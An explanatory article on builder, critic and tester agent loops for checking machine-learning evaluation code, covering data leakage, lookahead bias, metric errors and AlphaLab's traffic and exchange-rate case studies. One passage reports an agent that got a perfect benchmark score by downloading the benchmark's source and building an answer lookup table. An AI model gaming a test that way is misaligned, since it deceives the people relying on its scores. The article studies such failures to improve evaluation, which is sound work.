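# Builder, critic and tester loops for checking evaluation code written by language-model agents

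## Evaluation code and the errors that inflate a score

A builder, critic and tester loop is a method for checking evaluation code written by language-model agents. An agent here is a language model with access to tools such as a command line, so it can write a program, run it, read the output and continue without a person at each step. Evaluation code is the program that scores a machine-learning experiment. It loads the data, splits them into parts, runs a candidate model and computes how well the model did.

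Agents now write the scoring program because they run the whole experiment. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Morgan Stanley that starts from a dataset and an objective in plain language. The system has forecast road traffic, trained small language models and sped up GPU code. Each job needs a different scoring program, which the system writes itself.

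In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants write evaluation code for 20 AI agents. Without special guidance, only 17.5% of the programs both ran and gave a meaningful result at the first attempt. Instructions, templates and up-to-date library documentation raised that to 65%, and newer models may well do better. Crashes are easy to notice, but the study also counted as failures some programs that ran without reporting an error. These gave every agent the same score, used invented data, or treated the agent's own predictions as the correct answers.

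### Training, validation and test data

A model can do well on examples it has already seen by remembering them, so developers divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data as often as they like, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how the finished model will do on new cases. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that checks for mistakes in this division, describes the same three parts but calls the validation data "evaluation data".

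The rule about using test data once exists because each time someone keeps a version that scored well on a set of rows, the choice adapts a little to the quirks of those rows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) formalizes this for a research agent that repeatedly changes a training script, trains a model, and queries its score on one validation set. After many such queries, the gap between the reported error and the true error can in principle be large, even if every line of the code is correct.

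Held-out data, which the agents never see and which are used only to check the final result, guard against this. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents working on Quran recitations, the experimenters held back about 40% of the recordings and scored the final programs on them themselves, because the ordinary score could not distinguish a better algorithm from memorised answers. However, evaluation code also computes the held-out score, so an error in that code can make the held-out score wrong too.

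### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information from the test data, or about the answers, that it would not have in use. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that should predict a person's yearly salary from various facts about them. If one of those facts is the person's monthly salary, the model will rely on it and ignore the rest.

Test rows that also occur in the training data inflate a score too. Suppose a model is right on 70% of new cases and on all the cases it has memorised. If 10% of the test rows are duplicates of training rows, it scores 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%, three points above its accuracy on new cases. A model with true accuracy *a* gains *d*(1 − *a*) when a share *d* of the test rows are duplicates and it remembers all of them. Weak models therefore gain more than strong ones. At 10% duplication, a model that is right half the time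 gains five points, while one that is right 90% of the time gains one.

Real models memorize only part of their training data. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) copied 20% of the test rows, with their labels, into the training data of eight datasets and compared each model with the same model trained without the copied rows. The leak raised AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by an average of 1.52 percentage points. Random forests, which can isolate a small region around a single row, gained 2.55 points, while logistic regression, a much less flexible method, gained 0.65. Four of the eight datasets had clean scores above 0.98, so their scores could rise by less than 2 points.

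Language models have more capacity to memorise. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) fine-tuned models to find security flaws in code and leaked the same 20% of the test set. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with completeness, rose by 0.08 to 0.11 and kept rising almost linearly as more of the test set leaked.

Leaks differ in how much they change the score. Sharma also tried choosing the input columns with the help of the test answers, which added 1.93 points, and rescaling the columns with averages taken over all rows, including test rows, which changed the score by −0.01. Both break the rule that the test data must stay out of model building. A reviewer who treats them alike will spend effort on an error that barely affects the score, at least in tables with a random split. Sharma did not test data ordered in time.

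*SemPipes* (2026) found leakage in several machine-learning programs written by agents, and suggests that two of the systems were reproducing bad habits from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It calls its own search superficial, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Whether agents look directly at test data seems to depend on the setting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for this, and neither of the two research systems it examined looked at the test data during training. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that got a perfect score on a set of finance questions by downloading the benchmark's public source, extracting the answers and building a lookup table. The team discovered this by reading the code.

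### Lookahead bias, walk-forward evaluation and the embargo

Lookahead bias is a form of leakage in which a forecast uses information that did not yet exist when the forecast was supposedly made. For example, a program has this fault if it forecasts Tuesday's sales using the average for that whole week, because the average includes Tuesday. Publication delays can cause the same error in a way that is harder to notice. A forecast dated 1 April should not use a March figure that a statistics office releases in late April. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) uses economic series only with their real publication delay.

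Random splitting is harmless for many tables but can cause lookahead bias in a time series. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, demonstrates this on pure noise, where no forecast can have any skill. Li divided the series into five parts and, for each part, tested a model trained on the other four. The information coefficient, a correlation between forecasts and outcomes, was +0.32 when the rows were shuffled first and +0.004 when each part was an unbroken stretch of time. Both schemes trained on the same amount of future data, but shuffling inflated the score by putting training rows right beside test rows. Where each answer covers several periods, neighbouring rows share part of the same answer.

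Walk-forward evaluation avoids training on future data. The program trains a model on a stretch of the past, tests it on the period that follows, then moves both periods forward and repeats. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of ranking shares, uses a typical layout. Each pass trains on 500 trading days, chooses between versions on the next 60, discards the next 20 and tests on the 125 after that. Four passes give 500 consecutive test days, each scored by a model that had seen only earlier data.

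The 20 discarded days are an embargo, a gap between the data used to develop the model and the data used to test it. The inputs in that study summarise up to 20 days of history, so without the gap, the inputs for the first test days would include days already used to develop the model.

An embargo also removes training rows whose answers were not yet known when the forecast was made. Suppose a model forecasts the return over the next five trading days and makes its first test forecast on day 101. The answer for the day 100 training row is the return up to day 105, which nobody knew on day 101. Under Li's condition, a row from time *s* is usable at time *t* only if *s* + *H* ≤ *t*, where *H* is the length of the forecast. The last usable row is therefore day 96, and days 97 to 100 must be removed.

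The rule is easy to forget because the code runs without it. *4Cast Lab* (2026) gives the same rule (drop one row fewer than the forecast length) and says that the forecasting application it describes does not apply it automatically. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting* requires a gap at least as long as the forecast and sets it before the evaluation starts, so that nobody can tune it.

### Metric errors

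A metric error is a score that the code computes wrongly, or that measures something other than its name suggests. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a real example in which an agent had to predict which of three outcomes occurred in a contest between chatbots. Its score was log-loss, which penalizes putting low probability on the actual outcome and is 0 for perfect predictions. The agent's code stored the right answers as words but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible answers. Because none of them matched, the function returned 0.0 whatever the predictions were.

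The other kind of error is code that looks sound but doesn't follow its plan. Zhou and colleagues saw assistants write careful plans for judging an answer's meaning and then implement them by counting keywords. Such a program can run without errors and return plausible, varied numbers, so the error can be found only by comparing the code with the plan.

### Why a search makes these errors worse

A faulty score gives a researcher who runs one experiment one wrong number, but it can also misdirect an agent's later work, because the agent runs dozens of experiments (AlphaLab allows 50 per campaign) and uses the score to choose which to pursue.

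The model in the earlier example is right on 70% of new cases but scores 73% because of duplicates. Suppose a second model is right on 72% of new cases and memorises nothing, so it also gets 72% of the duplicates right. The faulty test scores the first model higher, so the agent keeps the worse model. Its next experiments are variations on that model, and any change that helps it memorise more will look like progress. An error that raised every score equally would not change the ranking, but leakage rarely does so because some models exploit it better than others.

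Errors in evaluation code also affect later work. AlphaLab's agents share a file of lessons from past experiments, and Hogan and colleagues warn that if the metric is wrong, this file fills with false knowledge and "errors compound silently".

When each candidate includes its own scoring code, one bug can determine the result, because the search picks the best score it finds. If 2% of candidates contain a bug that yields a near-perfect score, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In the log-loss case, the search did pick the candidate that scored 0.0, and no correctly scored model could have displaced it.

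Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how unreliable scoring affects a long search. Their system competed in 30 past Kaggle competitions, and they reported the percentage of human entrants it would have beaten. With fixed data splits, hidden answers and scoring outside the agents' control, it reached 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. When the agents chose their own splits and reported their own scores, the result did not improve with more time, at 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. Because the comparison changes several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the loss came from bugs and how much from lucky splits. Under the fixed scoring, choosing the winner on fresh data instead of the data that had guided the search made very little difference, which is evidence against the usual suspicion that the agents had simply overfitted their validation data.

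Taking the scoring away from the agents is a strong remedy where it is possible, but it required some human preparation of each task. A system that starts from a dataset and a sentence does not get that preparation, so it has to check the evaluation code it has written.

### Builder, critic and tester

It is better to check the code itself, because the finished result reveals little. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot methodological faults in papers that research systems had produced. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

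AlphaLab's version of the loop divides this work among three agents. The builder writes the evaluation code and fixes it after review. The critic reads the code and reports errors but does not edit it. It works in a fresh context, a new session that contains the code but not the conversation that produced it. The tester writes and runs automated tests of the code.

A review of this kind can raise a false alarm, which is a finding against correct code. For example, the critic might report that a program rescales its columns with the test rows included, when an earlier line had already removed those rows. This can lead to another pass through the code or, worse, to a builder that believes the critic and breaks something that worked. A review can also miss a real error, such as a table join that copies test rows into the training data. Making the critic more suspicious usually reduces missed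 errors but adds false alarms, so judging a critic requires knowing how often it objects to correct code as well as how many errors it has caught.

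## AlphaLab's traffic forecasts: the builder, critic and tester at work

AlphaLab's developers have published a step-by-step account of the loop on one task, forecasting road traffic. In about 40 minutes, the three agents wrote the evaluation code, found two faults in it, repaired both and tested the result. Neither fault would probably have changed the campaign's main score if it had been left in, so the run shows how the loop works but is weaker evidence of how useful it is.

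### Where evaluation building fits

AlphaLab can start from different amounts of human preparation. In a 2026 talk, Brendan Rappazzo of Morgan Stanley describes two extremes. A trading team that already has data scripts, an evaluation and a few good models can ask AlphaLab only to run more experiments. Another user might supply only the path to a dataset and a sentence about what to predict, so AlphaLab has to write the evaluation code.

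Such a campaign begins with a short preparatory step, in which a language model looks at the data and fills in 11 files that describe the task. These files, which the developers call an adapter, define the metric, summarise what is known about the subject and contain the instructions for each agent.

AlphaLab then works in three phases. In the first, an explorer agent analyses the data, searches the web for papers and writes up its findings. In the second, the builder, critic and tester produce the evaluation code. In the third, a strategist agent proposes experiments, and worker agents write the models, train them on a GPU cluster and report the scores. Hogan and colleagues put the cost of a whole campaign at $150 to $200 in model provider fees.

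Rappazzo's reason for giving the second phase to several agents is that language models are not malicious but can make "very silly mistakes".

### The loop step by step

The loop runs as follows:

1. The builder receives the explorer's findings and writes the evaluation code.
2. The critic opens the code in a fresh context and reads every file, looking for data leakage, lookahead bias and metric errors. It returns a verdict of "PASS" or "NEEDS FIXES". With the second verdict comes a list of findings and the lines of code they concern.
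3. If the code needs fixes, the builder makes them and the critic reviews the code again.
4. Once the critic passes the code, the tester writes automated tests and runs them. Any problem it finds goes back to the builder.
5. The loop stops when all tests pass, or when it reaches the iteration cap.

The critic starts with a fresh context, but AlphaLab gives every agent the adapter's summary of the subject, so the builder and the critic work from the same description of the data and the metric. If that description is wrong, the builder will follow it and the critic will check the code against it. For common kinds of task, including time series, the system edits a ready-made adapter to fit the data. For an unfamiliar task, the model writes the whole adapter, including the instructions for its own critic.

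The talk describes a slightly different loop, in which the builder's code goes to both reviewers and the process continues until all the agents are "happy" with it. In the written version of the talk, the critic handles conceptual questions, such as whether information leaks from the future, and the tester checks that the program behaves as intended.

The two stopping rules can give different results. A computer can check whether the tests pass, but the critic's acceptance is a judgment, and a critic that always finds something else to criticize could keep the loop going indefinitely. The difference did not matter on the traffic task, because the critic accepted the code before the tester started and the tests then passed.

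### The forecasting task

The data come from 862 sensors on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each sensor records hourly occupancy, the fraction of the hour that a vehicle is over it. The task is to forecast the next 24 hours at every sensor. The test covers seven successive windows, which makes 862 × 7 = 6,034 forecasts of 24 values each.

AlphaLab ranked its traffic models by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. If four forecasts miss by 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, the average miss is 0.02 but the RMSE is about 0.026.

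The baseline forecast repeats the value from the same hour one week earlier and has an RMSE of 0.0287. In the campaign that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for all the agents, the best model had an RMSE of 0.02204, which is 23% lower than the baseline. The best model in a separate campaign with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.02142, or 25% lower.

The leading candidates were much closer to each other than to this baseline. The two best models in the Opus campaign scored 0.02142 and 0.02153, a difference of about half a percent. A small error in the evaluation code could change which of them won.

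### What the builder wrote

The published account describes the loop as it ran in the GPT-5.2 campaign. The explorer had found that traffic at a given hour correlates more strongly with traffic at the same hour a week earlier (0.95) than a day earlier (0.87), as one would expect, since Saturday morning traffic is more like the previous Saturday's than Friday's. The builder received these findings and wrote five files.

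| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| `runner.py` | Loads the data, runs the seven test windows and saves the scores |
| `data_prep.py` | Reads the raw data, separates the history a model may see from the hours it must forecast, and adds calendar information |
| `metrics.py` | Computes RMSE and two other error measures, and checks that there are 6,034 forecasts |
| `config.py` | Holds the settings of an experiment, such as how much history the model sees |
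| `baseline_train.py` | Produces simple forecasts, such as last week's values, as a sanity check |

To try a new model, a worker writes one function that fits it to the training data and another that takes a sensor's recent history and returns a forecast. The shared evaluation code supplies the history and computes the score. A candidate is therefore less likely to win the search because of a bug in its own scoring, as one did in the log-loss case described earlier. Sharing the code also means that a leak in `data_prep.py` could affect every experiment in the campaign.

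Checking that there are 6,034 forecasts is an easy safeguard. Without this check, a program that skipped some sensors because of missing values, for example, could report a good score on the easier part of the test. The check would not detect a program that produced all 6,034 forecasts but used some models that had access to the answers.

The simple forecasts provide a more informative check. The published RMSE for repeating last week's values on this dataset is 0.0287, and AlphaLab's own code gave the same figure. That forecast has nothing to tune, so the match is good evidence that the code used the right data and test windows and computed RMSE correctly. It provides little evidence about leakage into trained models, because repeating an old value involves no learning and a leak would have little chance to improve the result.

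### A context window that could include the answers

A forecasting model usually receives a context window, a fixed number of hours of sensor data leading up to the forecast, rather than the sensor's whole history. The critic's first finding was that `data_prep.py` could extend this window into the hours the model was supposed to forecast if someone requested a window longer than the available history.

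This can happen, for example, when a sensor has 300 hours of history and an experiment is set to use 336. Code that starts at the first hour and takes 336 rows goes 36 rows past the end of the history, and the first 24 of those rows are the values the model is supposed to predict. The builder fixed this by using the smaller of the requested length and the available history, so the model in this example would see 300 hours.

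The critic described this as an edge case affecting the first of the seven test windows, where the history is shortest, but it could still change the score substantially. Suppose a model's squared errors were equal across all seven windows, and it then forecast the first window perfectly by copying the answers. Its average squared error would fall by one seventh and its RMSE by about 7%, which is more than ten times the gap between the two best Opus models.

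This probably didn't happen in the traffic campaign, though, because each sensor had about 14,000 hours of data and the leading experiments used windows of only 336 or 672 hours.

The repair was still sensible, because it took one small change and protects anyone who later runs the code on shorter series. The finding also shows an advantage of reading code over looking at its output. A normal run on the traffic data would have given correct scores and no sign of a problem, but the critic could tell from the code how it would behave under other settings.

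### The wrong season in MASE

The second finding was a metric error in the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. This measure divides a model's average error by the average error of a simple seasonal forecast, so that scores are easier to compare across datasets with different units. The seasonal forecast repeats the value from *m* periods earlier:

MASE = (average of |actual − forecast| in the test) ÷ (average of |*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₘ| in the training data)

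Lower scores are better, and a score of 0.5 means the model's average error is half the error the seasonal forecast made on the training data. The score depends on *m*, the seasonal period. With hourly data, *m* = 24 compares each value with the one from the same hour the previous day, and *m* = 168 with the one from the same hour the previous week.

The builder had used 168. The critic pointed out that the standard benchmark for this dataset uses 24.

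An invented example shows how much this matters. In the first of two weeks, each starting on a Monday, one sensor's 8 a.m. reading is 0.13 on weekdays and 0.04 on weekend days. In the second week, it is 0.12 on weekdays and 0.03 on weekend days.

The daily comparison covers 13 pairs of neighbouring days, ten of which show no change. The other three are the moves into the first weekend (0.09), the second Monday (0.08) and the second weekend (0.09). These changes add up to 0.26, so the average across all 13 pairs is 0.26 ÷ 13 = 0.02.

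The weekly comparison has seven pairs, one for each day. Every reading fell by 0.01 between the two weeks, so the average difference is 0.01.

If a model's forecasts miss by 0.008 on average, its MASE is 0.008 ÷ 0.02 = 0.4 with the daily period and 0.008 ÷ 0.01 = 0.8 with the weekly one. The same forecasts get twice the MASE with the weekly period because last week's value is a more accurate baseline than yesterday's.

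The real data should show the same effect, but a smaller one. If a series has a steady average and variance σ², the mean squared difference between values *m* hours apart is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. The explorer found correlations of 0.87 for values a day apart and 0.95 for values a week apart, so day-to-day differences should typically be √(0.13 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.6 times as large as week-to-week differences. If average absolute differences have roughly the same ratio, the builder's version would have raised every MASE by about 60%.

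### What the MASE finding was worth

This error made the results look worse, so anyone comparing AlphaLab's MASE with published figures would have underestimated its models. It was worth correcting, but the usual worry about evaluation code written by agents is the opposite, that it will make a poor model look good.

Changing the seasonal period from 168 to 24 also had no effect on the search, because AlphaLab ranked the experiments by RMSE, which does not use a seasonal period. The developers' published comparison with earlier traffic models uses RMSE too. The repair affected only a secondary measure that someone might later have compared with other published results.

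Even a search guided by MASE might have had the same result. The ranking stays the same if the code divides all errors by one number for the whole dataset, because changing the seasonal period then multiplies every model's score by the same factor. If each sensor has its own divisor, changing the period gives some sensors more weight relative to others, and two models with close scores could swap places.

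The builder's choice of 168 was reasonable. The explorer had found that the weekly pattern was the stronger one, and the campaign's main baseline repeated last week's value. A team that only wanted to measure its models' improvement on that baseline could have kept 168 and labelled it clearly, and the critic's objection would then have been close to a false alarm. The choice was a real error here because people would read the score as the benchmark's MASE.

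To find the problem, the critic had to know, or look up, what other researchers use for this dataset. (All AlphaLab agents can search the web.) Checking only the code's internal consistency would have missed it, because the formula was valid, the arithmetic was presumably right, and the code would have run without errors.

### The second review and the tests

After the builder had made both repairs, the critic read the code again and passed it. The tester then wrote 23 tests in four modules:

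- Tests of data preparation checked that the history and the forecast period lined up and did not overlap.
- Metric tests compared the program's RMSE and mean absolute error with answers calculated by hand for a few numbers.
- Baseline tests checked that the seasonal forecast returned the expected values.
- An integration test ran the whole program on ten sensors.

All 23 tests passed the first time. That is reassuring about the parts of the program they exercised, but it also means the tester found no problems in this run beyond the two that the critic had already found by reading the code.

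The tests may not have confirmed the repairs either. The overlap test directly concerns the context-window fault, but it would trigger the fault only if it required more history than a sensor had. The developers describe the metric tests as covering RMSE and mean absolute error, so the critic's second reading is the main assurance that the seasonal period was corrected.

### How many rounds, and at what cost

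AlphaLab reports that the loop resolves substantive problems within 5 to 10 iterations. A cap on iterations seems useful because an agent assigned to find errors can keep raising minor points after the serious ones are resolved, so the loop can't depend on it running out of objections.

The figure of 5 to 10 comes from people who have watched the system run. They have not published how many loops they looked at, how many new errors turned up in each iteration, or how they decided that a problem was resolved. The loop can only resolve problems that one of its agents has noticed, and the developers later found errors in other campaigns that both reviewers had missed.

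It isn't clear what counts as an iteration either. In the traffic run, the critic found problems, the builder repaired them, and a second review found nothing more. The developers report "3 agent turns", but the sequence they list has five: builder, critic, builder, critic, tester. They may have been counting the agents. Anyone copying the limit of five needs to decide what it counts, because the traffic run used only two of five reviews but would have reached a limit of five turns just as the tester finished.

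Across AlphaLab's campaigns, building the evaluation used about 0.5% to 1% of all tokens, while the experiments that followed used 97% to 98%. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge for them. The GPT-5.2 traffic campaign used about 75 million tokens and cost about $180. If the same share applied there and cost was proportional to tokens, writing, reviewing and testing the evaluation code took about 375,000 to 750,000 tokens and cost about $1 to $2.

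The traffic loop took 40 minutes, a little under the hour that Hogan and colleagues give as typical for this phase, while the experiments in a campaign occupied the GPUs for 12 to 48 hours. Ten times as much reviewing would have added less than $20, so cost is a weak reason to stop the loop early. A low cap on rounds makes sense mainly if more rounds are likely to waste the builder's effort or damage working code.

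## AlphaLab's exchange-rate backtest: catching lookahead bias

The faults the critic found in the traffic code probably did not affect that campaign's main score. In a campaign on exchange rates, the critic found lookahead bias, which can make a worthless trading strategy look profitable. The builder fixed it before any experiment ran. The campaign's best result was still unreliable, partly because it came from so few trades and possibly also because the code computed the score incorrectly.

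### From a forecast to a Sharpe ratio

Hogan and colleagues gave AlphaLab eight synthetic series of daily exchange rates against the US dollar, each covering 6,071 business days between 1990 and 2013. The system had to forecast every series 30 business days ahead. Each experiment included 40 test forecasts, one for each of the five test windows per currency.

AlphaLab had no ready-made adapter for exchange rates, so a language model wrote one from scratch and chose a walk-forward evaluation with an embargo.

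The evaluation code was a backtest, which simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. It bought a currency if the model predicted a rise and sold it if the model predicted a fall:

profit = sign(predicted 30-day return) × actual 30-day return

If the currency gains 3%, the trade earns 3% when the model predicted a rise and loses 3% when it predicted a fall. Predicted rises of 0.1% and 10% lead to the same position, so only the direction of the forecast matters. The backtest did not include trading costs.

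The main score was the Sharpe ratio. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. If five trades return 3%, −1%, 2%, 0% and 1%, and the risk-free return is zero, the average is 1% and the standard deviation is 1.58%, so the Sharpe ratio per trade is 0.63.

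Traders usually quote this ratio as an annual figure. A year has 252 trading days, or 8.4 trades of 30 days each. If the trades are independent, the average return over a year is 8.4 times that of one trade, but the standard deviation is √8.4 times as large. The annual ratio is therefore √8.4 ≈ 2.9 times the ratio per trade, or 1.8 in this example. If the first trade had lost 3% instead of gaining 3%, the annual ratio would have been −0.3.

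The conversion is wrong when good and bad periods tend to come in runs. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, found that the conversion can then overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%.

### A volatility feature that included the current day

The builder's code gave the models a rolling volatility, the standard deviation of the last few daily returns, as an input. The critic found that the calculation included the current day's closing price, which would not yet exist when the models made their forecasts.

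In an invented example, a currency closes at 100.00 on Monday, 101.00 on Tuesday, 99.99 on Wednesday and 100.99 on Thursday, so its daily returns are +1%, −1% and +1%. On Friday morning, a model makes a forecast using a three-day volatility. The table gives three possible outcomes for Friday.

| Friday's close | Friday's return | Volatility including Friday | Volatility with a one-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
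| 106.04 | +5% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 100.99 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 95.94 | −5% | 3.1% | 1.2% |

With a one-day lag, the feature covers Tuesday to Thursday, so Friday's price doesn't affect it. Without the lag, a value of 3.1% in the model's input on Friday morning shows that a large move is coming, but not whether the price will rise or fall.

A model that also has Wednesday's and Thursday's returns can narrow Friday's return to two values, equally far above and below the average of those two days. Here the average is zero, so the two values are +5% and −5%. After a steady rise or fall, both values can have the same sign, in which case the feature also reveals the direction. In markets where the largest moves are usually falls, the size alone is a clue to the direction.

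The leak probably improved results little in this backtest, which rewards only the direction of a 30-day move. Suppose daily returns are independent and normally distributed, and the 30-day return includes the current day. A model given the current day's exact return, and no other information about the future, would predict the 30-day direction correctly about 56% of the time and have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.43. AlphaLab's simple baseline forecasts achieved about 0.16, so this would be a large improvement. Giving the model only the size of that day's move, without the direction, would usually help far less.

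Leaking the direction of future price moves can enormously inflate the backtest results of a strategy that trades every day. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) deliberately gave a strategy for US shares the next day's returns, and the strategy's Sharpe ratio rose to 34.7.

The same line of code can be correct in a different backtest. Gencay's program calculates its inputs from prices up to and including day *t*, but holds the position only from day *t* + 1, so it can use the closing price of day *t* without lookahead bias. To recognise AlphaLab's error, the critic had to work out when the forecast was made as well as what the formula contained.

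The tester confirmed the repair, and the loop ended after three iterations. This case is better evidence of the critic's usefulness than the traffic campaign, because the fault would have occurred in normal use and the system had written the critic's instructions itself. However, Hogan and colleagues did not run the experiments with the faulty feature, so nobody knows how much the fault would have changed the scores.

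### The embargo finding that the critic let pass

The critic also reported that the embargo applied to `fit()`, which trains a model, but not to `predict()`, which receives recent history and returns a forecast. It classed this finding as non-blocking, so the system documented it for future improvement and continued.

That was reasonable for ordinary price histories. Suppose a model makes a forecast on day 1,001. `fit()` must leave out every training row after day 970, because the answers for those rows were not yet known. But the closing price on day 1,000 is already public, and a real forecaster would use it. Removing the latest 30 days from the history given to `predict()` would make the test harder than real use without preventing any leak.

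The omission would matter in other circumstances:

- **Late data.** If an economic figure for day 1,000 comes out on day 1,010, a forecast on day 1,001 cannot use it.
- **Inputs that extend into the future.** An experiment might add earlier 30-day returns as inputs and label each with its starting date. The value labelled day 990 would then contain prices up to day 1,020.
- **A misunderstanding of the setting.** Someone might set a five-day embargo to represent a delay in receiving prices. The model would still see the latest prices, and the backtest would be too optimistic.

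The severity of the finding therefore depended on the 43 experiments that worker agents would later write with inputs of their own choosing. The critic could see that the current inputs were safe, but a note would protect the later experiments only if the workers read it. Renaming the setting "training embargo" would have taken almost no work and removed the risk of misunderstanding.

The critic's standard also seems to have varied between campaigns. On the traffic task, it sent the code back because the context window could include the answers under an unusual setting, but here it accepted a weakness that required an unusual input. The difference is defensible because the traffic code was wrong whenever the problem arose, whereas giving `predict()` the latest history is normally correct. Still, another critic could easily have made the embargo a blocking finding and started another round.

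### How precise is a score from 40 trades?

Of the 43 experiments, 29 produced a valid Sharpe ratio, and 22 of those were negative. The best model, a TimesNet neural network, had an annual ratio of 4.21, and the next two had ratios of 2.78 and 0.75. In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) expects true annual ratios to be not much larger than about 2.5.

AlphaLab's own report on the experiment described the score as "not reliable evidence of edge" (a real advantage in trading). It cited the small number of trades, the lack of a correction for dependence between returns, and leverage (trading with borrowed money) of five to eight times. Leverage that is the same for every trade multiplies the average and standard deviation of profits equally, so it makes losses larger without changing the Sharpe ratio.

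The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between samples of the same size. For *n* independent trades with a Sharpe ratio of *s* per trade, it is approximately

standard error per trade = √((1 + *s*²/2) ÷ *n*)

Dividing TimesNet's annual ratio of 4.21 by 2.9 gives about 1.45 per trade. With 40 independent trades, the standard error is √((1 + 1.45²/2) ÷ 40) ≈ 0.23 per trade, or 0.66 a year. With five trades, it is 0.64 per trade, or 1.86 a year.

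Whether luck could produce the score depends on how much the ratio varies for a strategy with no skill. For such a strategy, *s* = 0 and the standard error is 1/√*n*, which is 0.46 when annualized for 40 trades and 1.30 for five.

Both sample sizes matter because the 40 trades were not independent. All eight currencies trade against the dollar, so if they shared the same five test windows, a fall in the dollar would have lifted many of them together. Had they been perfectly correlated, the eight trades in each window would have counted as one. The real correlations were lower, although AlphaLab's explorer found a correlation of 0.80 between one pair of currencies and a common factor explaining 45% of the variation across all eight. If every pair had the same correlation, consistent with that 45%, 40 trades from a strategy that bought all eight currencies would provide about as much information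 as 11 independent trades. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) urges similar care in treating the number of test periods as the effective sample size.

### The best of 29

TimesNet was also the winner among 29 experiments, and a winner's score tends to be partly luck. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the highest of *N* independent scores when none of the strategies has any skill. Measured in standard errors, its expected value is

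(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))

Here γ ≈ 0.577 and *e* ≈ 2.718 are constants, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For *N* = 29, the result is 2.06. Multiplying 2.06 by the standard error gives the score expected from luck alone.

| Annual Sharpe ratio | 5 independent trades | 40 independent trades |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at the observed 4.21 | 1.86 | 0.66 |
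| Standard error with no skill | 1.30 | 0.46 |
| Expected best of 29 with no skill | 2.67 | 0.94 |

If the 40 trades were independent, luck would not be a plausible explanation for a Sharpe ratio of 4.21, which would be about nine standard errors above zero. With only five trades, luck is plausible. The normal approximation is poor for so few trades because their returns are sometimes similar by chance, which makes their standard deviation tiny and their Sharpe ratio huge. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives the exact distribution for normal returns, a rescaled *t* distribution. Under that distribution, a strategy with no skill has a 1.6% chance of reaching 4.21 in five trades, and the best of 29 independent strategies with no skill has a 37% chance.

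*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) shows that luck alone can produce a high score in a larger search. After 545 trials, with 139 days of test data, the best score expected from luck was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized, which is almost the same as TimesNet's score.

The number of experiments is only a rough guide to the number of chances a search has had. Similar models make similar trades, which lowers the effective number of chances. Trying several versions within one experiment raises it if the agent compares them on the test windows.

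In Gencay's study, the best strategy from an agent's 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search, against 1.15 for buying and holding the shares. Gencay applied the test from *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014), which compares a winner with the best score expected from luck. The strategy reached a confidence level of 0.86, below the required 0.95. On later data, its Sharpe ratio was only 0.18, against 0.60 for buying and holding.

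This correction does not replace a search for leaks. The strategy that used the next day's returns passed the same test with a confidence of 1.00, and it scored even higher on the later data because that data contained the leak too. AlphaLab's critic could remove the volatility error, but even in a perfectly clean backtest, five test windows would have been too few to choose between 29 models.

More test data would have helped. If the five windows ran one after another, they covered 150 business days, or about seven months, of a 23-year dataset. Under Bailey and colleagues' formula, a single series needs about 4.2 years of test data before the expected best annual ratio among 29 strategies with no skill falls to 1. Confirming a small advantage takes longer. Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data for its estimated ratio to be two standard errors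 above zero. By the same rule, a strategy with a ratio of 0.16, like AlphaLab's baselines, would need more than 150 years of data from a single series.

### Scores that perfect forecasts could not reach

Some of the published scores are hard to reconcile with the backtest as Hogan and colleagues describe it. Because every position has the same size, a model that gets every direction right would have the highest possible Sharpe ratio. Its profits would be the absolute values of the returns. If the returns are normally distributed, the average profit is 1.32 times the standard deviation of the profits, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.8.

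A score of 4.21 across 40 pooled trades would therefore require almost perfect forecasts and a favourable set of returns. The lowest score on the leaderboard, −23.9, is even stranger, because getting every direction wrong should give about −3.8. With no trading costs, reversing all the worst model's trades would have produced a score of +23.9.

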